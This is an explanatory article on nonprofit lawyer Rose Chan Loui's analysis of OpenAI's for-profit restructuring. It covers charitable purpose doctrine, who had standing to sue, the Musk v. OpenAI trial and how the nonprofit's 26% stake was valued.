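# Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

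## Who Rose Chan Loui is and how OpenAI was built

Rose Chan Loui is a California lawyer who works on nonprofit and tax law. She is the founding executive director of the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law. Since January 2024 she has analysed the legal structure of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc., usually called the nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a commercial arm, and in 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control.

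Chan Loui argued that nonprofit law put serious obstacles in the way of the restructuring. The purpose written into a charity's founding document binds its board and its assets. She read OpenAI's purpose as tied to control of the business, since the nonprofit's main activity was to oversee how its own company developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Can OpenAI Abandon Its Non-Profit "Purpose"?* (2025), Chan Loui granted that a nonprofit paid to step aside could become one of the best-funded grant-making foundations in the country and do a lot of good. But it would still have lost its power to direct AGI development from inside. "It's not a numerical amount. It's a position that is rare," she told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed her four times,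 in November 2024.

A nonprofit lawyer's view mattered because most people were discussing OpenAI as an ordinary technology company. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days, press coverage centred on him. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill, Chan Loui, and Jill Horwitz, a professor of law and medicine, objected in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that the nonprofit and its purposes "should have been the star of the show". Shareholders can mostly settle a company's restructuring among themselves, but a charity has no shareholders, and state attorneys general police what its board does with its property. Lawyers also had few precedents. Chan Loui told Reuters in February 2025 that nonprofits rarely turn into for-profit companies outside health care, according to a summary on the news page of the Lowell Milken Center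 for Philanthropy and Nonprofits.

She began her career at the law firm Latham & Watkins, contested tax assessments for the oil company ARCO, and co-founded the tax controversy group at Deloitte. Later, at the nonprofit law firm Rodriguez Horii Choi & Cafferata, she advised charities on matters from incorporation to governance. UCLA set up the centre in October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Before writing about OpenAI, she wrote articles on donor disclosure and the registration of foreign agents.

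Her main work on OpenAI, in order:

- January 2024: *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, with Aprill and Horwitz, in the journal Tax Notes Federal.
- March 2024: *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a short piece by the same three, based on the January article, on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog.
- August 2024: an article of her own in the Los Angeles Daily Journal on whether the structure protected the charitable mission.
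- November 2024: the first 80,000 Hours interview, with the host Rob Wiblin, and an article with Aprill and Horwitz in The Conversation.
- 12 February 2025: the second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* on Elon Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's stake. A Bloomberg Law op-ed with Horwitz followed the next day.
- 7 March 2025: the third interview, 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* on a court order in Musk's lawsuit.
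- 23 April 2025: *Can OpenAI Abandon Its Non-Profit "Purpose"?*, her own article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. It accompanied an appearance on the podcast Capitalisn't.
- 8 May 2025: the fourth interview, three days after OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

### The structure before 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and had no other entity for more than three years. In her 2024 work, Chan Loui quoted the purpose in its certificate of incorporation as providing funding for the research, development and distribution of AI technology, with a promise that the technology "will benefit the public". From February 2025 she quoted wording she described as current, which gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. The newer text makes the benefit the purpose and research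 one means to it, and her later arguments rely on that. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase she thought more aspirational than legal.

By 2019 the nonprofit had raised $130 million towards a goal of $1 billion. The company estimated at the time that it would need around $10 billion to build AGI, according to its December 2024 post *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. Donors were not going to supply that, so the board created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest and share the profits without running it. The nonprofit, the employees and some early investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, held the interests in it.

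Chan Loui has never treated this step as improper. Charities may own businesses, and her example is a spaghetti factory that is unrelated to its owner's charitable purpose, pays tax on its income and passes the rest to the charity. She also thought OpenAI was still complying with its purpose when it sought capital, because the wording she was working from in 2024 was about funding research. She found the amount of outside money unusual, since most of the subsidiaries she had seen belonged wholly or almost wholly to their charities.

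Microsoft invested in OpenAI LLC, an operating company below the partnership. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz called Microsoft a minority owner of the LLC, as OpenAI's website once had. Chan Loui corrected this in the November 2024 interview. She explained that OpenAI had changed its website in December 2023 to state that Microsoft held only a profits interest, a claim on a share of profits without ownership of the company. She and her colleagues suspected that questions from antitrust authorities had prompted the change.

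The nonprofit's board controlled both businesses through another entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned. This company was the general partner of the partnership and the manager of the operating company. Tax lawyers call it a disregarded entity because the tax authorities treat it as part of its owner. Chan Loui believed that newer investors had come in through other subsidiaries, but OpenAI had not disclosed enough for her to be sure.

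### Five protections for the purpose

In the November 2024 interview, Chan Loui picked out five features of this arrangement that she thought OpenAI had "very carefully set up to protect purpose".

OpenAI's nonprofit was the parent of the company and had full control over it. Most corporate foundations are instead controlled by the companies that created them to do some good with their profits. Altman said publicly in 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him that November, and almost all of the employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remarked that the letter might have meant more if its signers had not had a financial interest in a company reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. The episode suggests that the nonprofit had complete legal control but much less control in practice.

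The board also had to use that control for the charitable purpose, because its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit. OpenAI's contracts also put that purpose ahead of profit. When it announced the partnership, OpenAI (2019) stated that every investor and employee signed an agreement placing the company's obligation to its Charter, a published set of principles, ahead of their own financial stake. The LLC's operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and did not oblige the company ever to make a profit.

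A majority of the directors had to be independent, but OpenAI defined independence narrowly, as holding no equity in the business. Altman held none, so he counted as independent while running the company. Chan Loui noted the criticism that he had many other interests in OpenAI's partners, and she agreed with Wiblin that he was hardly independent in the ordinary sense. The 2019 rules were stricter for decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision on payouts. Only directors without a stake could vote on those.

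The profit cap limited what investors and employees could earn to a multiple of their investment, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. Chan Loui considered the threshold "pretty high". She calculated that at 100 times, Microsoft could take $1 trillion on a $10 billion investment. Microsoft's own cap may have been lower, because OpenAI applied the figure of 100 to its first round of investors, negotiated each cap separately and expected lower multiples in later rounds. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records that Altman spoke in 2021 of a cap in "single digits", apparently for new investments. It also cites press reports from 2023, which OpenAI had not acknowledged, that the cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

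Last, investors had no claim on AGI. Chan Loui explained that once OpenAI had built it, Microsoft and the other investors would have no share in its profits and no rights to its intellectual property, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when that point had come. OpenAI's former structure page, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, confirms the board's role and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. On paper, a vote of part-time directors could have cut off the company's largest backer. That power has not lasted, because under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in April 2026, revenue payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

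All five depended on a board willing to use them, and the business had become much larger than the nonprofit the board ran. Chan Loui pointed out that the nonprofit reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, while investors in 2024 valued the subsidiary at roughly $156 billion. To her, the subsidiary seemed to be controlling the nonprofit that was supposed to control it.

### What a public benefit corporation is

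The 2024 plan would have turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with shareholders. Its directors balance the shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, so they may accept a lower profit for the sake of that benefit. A California nonprofit public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a charity. It has no shareholders, may not distribute profits to private persons, and must by law use its assets for its charitable purpose. "The terms are so confusing," Chan Loui said while distinguishing the two in November 2024, and in the February interview she explained again that the Delaware form is very different from a public charity.

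Chan Loui called the Delaware company's commitment to the public good "purely aspirational" and suspected that the reports such companies publish on their good works serve mainly as public relations. This goes a little too far, because *Our structure*, a current page on OpenAI's website, says the new company must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders, and directors of a conventional company have no such duty. Her stronger argument, made in the ProMarket article, is that a typical Delaware public benefit corporation answers only to its own board on how, or whether, it serves the public.

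In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal experts and others against the restructuring, compared the directors' duties before and after. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing company put the charitable mission above all else. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such primary duty unless its certificate of incorporation added one. The change of legal form could therefore make the mission one consideration among several rather than the top priority, even with the nonprofit still in charge of the company.

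### Timeline of the restructuring

- Autumn 2024: OpenAI plans to remove the nonprofit from control and raises $6.6 billion, which investors can reclaim if the conversion is not complete within two years.
- December 2024: OpenAI publishes the details, under which the nonprofit would receive shares and fund work in health care, education and science, and the company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation.
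- May 2025: OpenAI reverses course on control but keeps the new corporate form, which Altman presents as "not a sale", in words that TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes.
- October 2025: the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised deal proceed, and on 28 October OpenAI completes the recapitalization, an exchange of the old capped interests for ordinary shares.
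- April and May 2026: Musk's lawsuit over the restructuring goes to trial in Oakland, where, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, the jury finds that he sued too late and the judge dismisses his claims.

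## Charitable purpose: when it may change and who may defend it

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have made the nonprofit a grant-maker for health care, education and science. Chan Loui first asked whether the law allowed this. She told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that a charity has some freedom to do something new with money it raises in future, but much less with "the charitable assets you already have today".

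How easily a charity can change its purpose depends partly on its certificate of incorporation. Many charities state a specific purpose and add a general clause permitting any other charitable purpose, which makes a later change easier. Chan Loui said that OpenAI's current certificate has no such clause, only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". She guessed that OpenAI adopted this strict wording when it brought in large outside investors. She also thought early emails that had become public suggested OpenAI had used its nonprofit status to recruit researchers who cared about developing AI responsibly.

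### The four grounds for a change

Chan Loui says a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible to fulfil, impracticable or wasteful. "Wasteful" here means only that the charity has more assets than its purpose requires, so it may redirect the surplus. In all four cases, the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one.

Lawyers call this doctrine cy pres, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible". The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, lists the same four grounds. The code covers charitable trusts, and OpenAI is a corporation, but Chan Loui explained in her March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that California law treats charitable assets as held in charitable trust even when the charity is not a trust.

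Three of the four grounds plainly did not fit OpenAI. Developing AGI for the public's benefit was still legal, and nobody had shown it to be impossible. OpenAI was also pleading for more money, which is hard to reconcile with having more than its purpose required. Chan Loui thought only impracticability was arguable, and she called it "a very tough hurdle".

The December plan did worse on the requirement that a new purpose stay close to the old one. Wiblin observed that the announcement left AI out of the foundation's aims, and that the smallest possible change would have kept the nonprofit working on AI in some way. Chan Loui agreed that a grant-making foundation would not approximate the original purpose, and the only overlap she could find was "that little science part". She suspected that OpenAI had copied the nonprofit hospital conversions of the 1990s, although the foundations those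 conversions created had to keep working on health.

If the nonprofit had to give up control, Chan Loui wanted it to monitor and evaluate AI companies, including OpenAI, and perhaps report on them. She said this watchdog role might be the closest substitute for control, though "definitely not the same". The advocacy group Encode, which opposed the restructuring outright, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit as an outside party. In Chan Loui's summary, Encode argued that OpenAI's purpose had not become impractical and that the public needed the nonprofit more than ever.

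### OpenAI's defence on purpose

In February 2025 Chan Loui was not sure that OpenAI had noticed the legal hurdle, so she put together its best case herself. OpenAI could argue that AGI requires far more capital than it has, and that investors will not supply it while a nonprofit controls the company. It could then conclude that the nonprofit's purpose has become impracticable under the existing structure, and that the structure must therefore be abandoned.

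OpenAI's lawyers had already made part of this argument in court. Chan Loui recounted a hearing in Musk's case at which the judge asked why the nonprofit could not continue while the company kept raising money. The lawyers answered that investors wanted the nonprofit to give up control first. They made a similar argument at the 2026 trial. According to The Decoder (2026), they said the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

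By March 2025 Chan Loui had come to understand OpenAI's position differently. As she now understood it, OpenAI believed it was keeping its purpose and had found another way to fulfill it. OpenAI's reasoning was that humanity is better off if it reaches AGI first, because there are bad actors in the field, and that doing so takes capital that investors will provide only if the nonprofit steps aside.

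This is a better legal argument than impracticability, because a charity that keeps its purpose does not need any of the four grounds for changing it. But it is harder to reconcile with the December plan. Chan Loui thought OpenAI would have to amend the certificate if the nonprofit became a foundation that only gave grants, since grant-making in health and education is outside the stated purpose.

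Her main objection, which applies to both versions, was that OpenAI was conflating two goals, building AGI and ensuring that AGI benefits people. The certificate does not describe OpenAI as an AGI development company, and she argued that such a purpose would not have earned it a tax exemption, because ordinary companies are trying to build AGI too. She cited a remark by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, that fulfilling the mission might mean not making all that money. She also recalled a promise on OpenAI's website to stop competing with another developer that was doing better and support it instead, which is hard to reconcile with a purpose of winning the race. Wiblin noted that this promise was meant for a situation in which AGI was close, but OpenAI's leaders were saying that it was.

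The wording of the certificate favours Chan Loui but is not conclusive. Conducting AI research is one of the listed means, and if OpenAI is more careful than its rivals, staying ahead of them might be the best way to secure the benefit. Wiblin doubted that a court could decide this, since judges do not usually rule on what is good for humanity. Chan Loui replied that OpenAI's argument "requires so much trust on everybody's part" and that she saw no reason to assume OpenAI was the best actor.

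OpenAI's claim about investors is easier to check, and later events count against it. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. A year later OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So investors were willing to fund a company that a nonprofit controlled, at least formally. They had also wanted OpenAI to remove the profit cap, and the October 2025 recapitalization did so. The limit on their returns may have bothered them more than the nonprofit's control did. If so, OpenAI had a case for changing the financial terms but a much weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control.

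### Who may take a charity to court

A rule about charitable purpose has little force unless someone can enforce it. Courts hear a case only from a party with standing, the legal right to bring it, and California gives few people standing over a charity's assets. In the March interview Chan Loui listed those who may sue to remedy a breach of charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or one of its members if it has any;
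- an officer of the charity;
- a director;
- a person with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails);
- the attorney general.

This list does not include ordinary donors or the public, even though OpenAI's purpose is to benefit all of humanity. The officers and directors on it are often the people whose decisions are in dispute, so in practice the attorney general is left to defend the charitable purpose.

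Musk did not fit easily into any of these categories. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He no longer qualified as a director, so he needed a contractual or property interest. An ordinary donation does not create one, but a gift restricted to a particular use might. Musk relied on emails in which he and the other founders discussed OpenAI's purpose. Chan Loui accepted that these put something in writing, but they were nothing like a typical grant agreement with specific conditions, and none entitled Musk to his money back.

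She described two ways a private party could act for the public if an attorney general did not. The first is relator status, in which the attorney general authorises someone to bring the case and continues to oversee it. California very rarely grants it. Most of the examples she had seen were disputes over who was entitled to hold a government office, and she had not seen it used for a charity. Musk had asked for relator status, and as of March 2025 the attorney general had apparently not replied.

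The other way is for the court to appoint what she called a "special interest party". She gave four conditions:

- the attorney general is not exercising their authority, for example because of a lack of money or staff;
- the charitable assets would otherwise go unprotected;
- the alleged misconduct is serious or egregious;
- the remedy sought is an appropriate way to enforce the charity's purposes.

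Chan Loui thought OpenAI's case could meet all four. She imagined a foundation with an interest in safe AI taking the role and paying for the litigation. Musk would remain in the case but would no longer be the main voice for the charity. She even thought the judge could make the appointment over an attorney general's objection if the judge concluded the attorney general was holding back for political reasons.

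The first condition looks harder to meet than she suggested. As she had said a month earlier, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had announced that they were examining the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief in Musk's case, assuring the court that she would protect the public's interest and hold OpenAI to its stated purpose. A judge would have had difficulty finding that nobody was protecting the charity's assets. Musk was still the plaintiff when the case reached trial.

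### Musk v. OpenAI

On 3 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district court for Northern California, refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction that would have blocked the restructuring until a trial. Chan Loui was not surprised, because Musk had to show that he was likely to win and the judge considered his standing to sue a toss-up.

On the substance, the judge was much more sympathetic to Musk. She wrote that if his donations had created a trust and OpenAI had breached it, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She noted that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had made commitments "foreswearing any intent to use OpenAI as a vehicle to enrich themselves". She offered to hear the charitable claim early, in the autumn of 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Musk's lawyer,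 Marc Toberoff, said his side would accept the offer.

Chan Loui called the order a big deal legally. Some commentators thought the judge had written it partly to prompt the attorneys general to act, since their standing was not in doubt, and she found this "a very plausible reading". The order also put OpenAI's directors in an awkward position, because they now knew a federal judge had serious concerns about the plan. She said they could be sued for breaching their duties if they went ahead, but she expected their liability insurance to protect them as long as they had studied the information diligently and had not been reckless.

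She also thought parts of the judge's reasoning were confused, because the order treated the existence of a trust as dependent on what Musk and the founders had agreed. Chan Loui said there was "really no question" that OpenAI held charitable assets, because it had committed itself to the public in its certificate and had to register with California's attorney general for that reason. In her view, Musk's expectations affected whether he could sue, but not whether OpenAI had obligations to the public.

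Chan Loui also did not see why the judge had put so much weight on federal tax benefits when the dispute was about state law. She thought only the tax authorities could act on Musk's deduction for his gifts. OpenAI's own exemption had probably saved it little, because any income from ChatGPT and its other commercial products was taxable in the for-profit subsidiary.

The trial did not begin until 27 April 2026, six months after OpenAI had completed the recapitalization. Chan Loui had explained in March 2025 that the purpose of an injunction is usually to avoid having to unwind a deal later. Musk was now asking the court to unwind this one. He wanted it to dismantle the for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

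Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman Trial Begins With Jury Selection* (2026). His suit had started with 26 claims and was now down to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the allegation that the founders had wrongly profited from the breach. He also accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI.

Musk's lawyers told the jury that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019 and moved its employees and intellectual property into the commercial arm. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had donated his $38 million without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Chan Loui had objected to this framing a year earlier. In her view, the restrictions came from OpenAI's certificate and its promises to the public, and would have existed even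 if Musk had given nothing.

The jury did not get that far. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline to sue, which Fortune (2026) gave as three years. OpenAI had argued that he was too late because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Schrager, who covered the trial for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reported that the judge had twice declined to decide this point herself because the facts were in dispute. The court was already hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict arrived, and an expert for Musk had just attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

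The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by evidence.

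In early 2025 Chan Loui named standing as Musk's main problem, but he lost because he sued too late. Both obstacles were specific to him. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. The trial therefore produced no ruling on whether racing to build AGI fulfils the purpose in OpenAI's certificate, or on whether any of the four grounds for changing that purpose applied.

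The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals cannot be relied on to enforce the rules for nonprofits. Chan Loui's account of standing leads to the same conclusion. The jury's finding was about when Musk knew enough to sue, so it does not establish that an attorney general would also be too late.

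## What the nonprofit was owed

A charity may sell its assets, but it has to receive fair market value, roughly the price that informed, independent parties would agree on. OpenAI accepted that it owed the nonprofit something for giving up control, so the dispute was over how much.

In the November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui split the nonprofit's stake into its rights to intellectual property, its claim on profits above the cap, and its control of the business. She left the valuation to investment bankers, saying, "I'm not an expert in this." She had heard figures from $37 billion to $80 billion. As she understood it, the lower figure was for the intellectual property, and the higher one was about half of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time, since investors and staff had stakes too.

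### Profits above the cap

The nonprofit's claim on profits was the hardest part to value. Microsoft could receive up to 100 times its investment before the nonprofit received anything. On $10 billion, that would be $1 trillion, and Microsoft had already invested more than $10 billion. Other investors and employees also had to be paid first. Chan Loui wondered whether the nonprofit therefore owned nothing, or whether it should still be paid for giving up any profits above the caps.

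Wiblin answered with an expected-value calculation. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would get basically nothing. But if OpenAI had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion ($990 billion once the investors' first trillion is excluded from the $100 trillion). OpenAI's possible outcomes were about as extreme as a company's can be, which made the claim more valuable because it paid only above a threshold.

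Nobody knows the probability. At 0.1% instead of 1%, the same claim is worth about $100 billion. Nobody outside the company knew the threshold either, and Wiblin had heard estimates of $200 billion and $1 trillion.

Chan Loui's more practical argument was that new investors were pressing OpenAI to remove the cap, and if they had thought a hundredfold return was enough, "they wouldn't bother to argue about it". This is good evidence that the nonprofit's claim had some value, though it doesn't show how much. Later investors probably had caps below 100 times their investment, so they may have been thinking of ordinary success rather than trillions of dollars.

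The AGI clause made it even harder to price what the nonprofit was owed, because the nonprofit stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from a delay. Any valuer would have had to guess when the nonprofit's own board would declare AGI.

### The price of control

Buyers usually pay extra for a stake that lets them run a company. Wiblin put this control premium at 20% or 40%, and Chan Loui had also heard 40%. She said the nonprofit's lawyers agreed in principle that it should receive one. For illustration, half of $157 billion is $78.5 billion, and adding 20% to 40% gives about $94 billion to $110 billion. Neither of them proposed that total, and the half share was a guess.

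Wiblin thought the premium for OpenAI should be much larger than for a furniture company. He imagined an auction in which Google, Microsoft and national governments all bid. Chan Loui doubted that Microsoft would allow one. She also asked whether anyone would have control after the conversion, since ownership might be spread among many shareholders. In that case the nonprofit would still lose control, but no buyer would gain it or have a reason to pay for it.

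Chan Loui also thought a market price would leave out the value of the nonprofit's position inside the company. Wiblin argued that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants might not buy as much influence, because foundations struggle to give away more than a few billion usefully. Chan Loui agreed, saying she had been looking at the question in "dollars and cents" but that part of the position was irreplaceable.

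Taken literally, this means the board should not have sold at any price, but Chan Loui did not take that position in November 2024. She thought the board might reasonably conclude that it could no longer impose its purpose on a company with so many outside investors. If someone sued, she expected a court to order a higher payment and leave the restructuring in place. But she wanted some of the nonprofit's new shares to carry voting rights, so that it could still speak up.

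### Cash or shares

Wiblin warned that if the nonprofit received only shares, it could be enormously rich on paper and still be unable to make grants, because shares in a private company are often hard to sell for years. He thought almost nobody was discussing this problem. He argued that the critical time to fund AI safety research and governance was before AGI arrived, and that the chance to shape the technology would mostly be gone by the time OpenAI was a mature public company.

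Chan Loui compared it to being left money in a will and "waiting for the other person to die". She favoured a mix of cash and shares, perhaps with a required annual cash payment, but noted that OpenAI was short of cash despite its valuation. Wiblin suggested a right to sell about 10% of the shares each year, which he thought was as much as a foundation could sensibly spend.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan mentioned only stock as compensation for the nonprofit. In the February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui said fair compensation would include "sufficient liquid resources."

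### Who was negotiating with whom

A sale like this is legally supposed to happen at arm's length, with each side pursuing its own interest. Chan Loui said the nonprofit therefore needed its own lawyers, which it had, and ideally its own valuation experts. She believed Goldman Sachs was advising OpenAI as a whole, mainly in its negotiations with Microsoft.

Altman had a conflict of interest because he was both chief executive of the company and a director of the nonprofit. By November 2024 he also wanted equity, which in Chan Loui's view made him like any other investor. She said he could present his case to the board but could not join its discussion or vote. The nonprofit's original employees had a similar conflict, since they had moved to the commercial arm and held financial interests in it, so they stood to gain if the nonprofit got less. That left only the directors with no stake in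 the business to represent the nonprofit. Chan Loui knew people assumed the newer directors had been chosen because they were friendlier to Altman, but she hoped they would still use independent judgement.

Investors could reclaim $6.6 billion if the conversion failed. Wiblin compared this to holding a gun to the company's head and asked how a deal made under that threat could be at arm's length. But he conceded in February that OpenAI could probably repay the money if business was going well.

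### Musk's offer

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake. Chan Loui thought the board had to consider the bid because OpenAI had "opened the market" by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit. In her view the board could refuse, but it needed reasons, such as the bid's effect on the charitable purpose or doubts about whether Musk had the money.

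Musk's lawyers said the nonprofit would return to its original purpose. On paper, that was closer to the law's requirements than OpenAI's plan. Chan Loui wanted to know whom Musk would put on the board, since control of a nonprofit normally changes hands through board seats. His ownership of xAI, a rival, could also raise antitrust objections, and he had not said whether he was offering cash.

Altman turned the offer down on Twitter almost at once. "It's not up to him," Chan Loui said. The decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which later rejected the bid as well.

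She thought the bid's most obvious effect was to set a floor on the price of the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI had reportedly been considering $30 billion to $40 billion, and it would now have to explain why $97.4 billion was not the fair price. Most people, she said, saw the offer as a tactic to stop OpenAI from getting the stake cheaply. The bid falls within the $94 billion to $110 billion range calculated above. But SoftBank was by then discussing an investment that valued OpenAI at $260 billion, and she was not sure that Musk's bid was high enough for a company worth that much.

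### What earlier conversions paid

The closest precedents for the price are the hospital and health insurer conversions of the 1990s, which state attorneys general allowed on condition that the value went into new foundations. For example, Blue Cross of California gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

Chan Loui relied on Horwitz, an expert on these cases, who warned that some of the resulting foundations are quite large but, in retrospect, should have received a lot more. A big endowment is therefore poor evidence of a fair price. The Blue Cross case also shows that paying in stock was not new. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, drew a different lesson from that case and wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to an independent organisation.

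### The 26% stake

When the recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit received ordinary shares worth about $130 billion, OpenAI's board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). According to OpenAI, this was 26% of the company, with Microsoft holding about 27% and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

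| Offer or estimate | Amount | Company valuation | Share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figure, late 2024 | $37.5 billion | $157 billion | 24% | given up |
| Half share, before any premium | $78.5 billion | $157 billion | 50% | given up |
| Musk's offer, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | $157–260 billion | 62–37% | passes to Musk's group |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% | kept |

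The final payment was about three and a half times the $37.5 billion discussed a year earlier, but nearly all of the increase came from the company's higher valuation, since the nonprofit's share rose by only about two percentage points. The bigger improvement was that the nonprofit no longer had to give up control in exchange. If its control is real, OpenAI owed it no control premium, and its 26% stake only had to compensate it for the lost profits and intellectual property.

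Critics thought the nonprofit still received too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz wrote that the nonprofit had held "the bulk of the profit interests" in a company worth well over $500 billion.

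The consumer group Public Citizen had objected in September 2025, when the proposed stake was $100 billion. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* proposed comparing OpenAI's $500 billion valuation with what the company would have been worth with the cap still in place. It argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference. That is a sensible way to measure what removing the cap was worth, but it sets a high minimum, because it would give the nonprofit the whole gain, which two independent parties would normally split. Public Citizen also wanted the money to go to independent charities, because it regarded the nonprofit as a rubber stamp for the company.

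OpenAI replies in part that independent financial advisers counselled the nonprofit's board, which was one of Chan Loui's requests, and that the board approved the terms unanimously. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether Altman, a board member, voted. One of his conflicts of interest had eased by then, since he was reportedly not taking equity in the new company.

OpenAI also points to a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. The nonprofit receives these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more of them the further the price is above that level. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 17% a year and, from a starting valuation of $500 billion, implies a company worth at least $5 trillion. The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's old claim on extreme success, but OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant".

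Whether the exchange was fair depends heavily on how much investors and staff could receive under the old caps. If they were entitled to the first $1 trillion, the nonprofit would do better with 26% of everything unless OpenAI eventually paid out more than about $1.35 trillion. If they were entitled to only the first $200 billion, the old claim was better above about $270 billion. (Both sums ignore the warrant and any later dilution.) OpenAI's valuation had reached $1.25 trillion by November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so with the lower threshold, the nonprofit gave up far more than it received. OpenAI could fairly respond that investors might not have financed such a large company with the cap in place.

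### What the Foundation holds and spends

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights appear to be the warrant. Together, the equity and rights came to about 31% of the company's value at the time.

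The stake is probably worth much more today, although its percentage has likely fallen. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders. If the $852 billion valuation reported that spring included the new money, the Foundation's 26% would have shrunk to about 22%. At the November valuation, 22% is worth roughly $275 billion. This estimate uses public figures and leaves out the warrant.

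The Foundation has granted very little of this so far. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (4 December 2026), it approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

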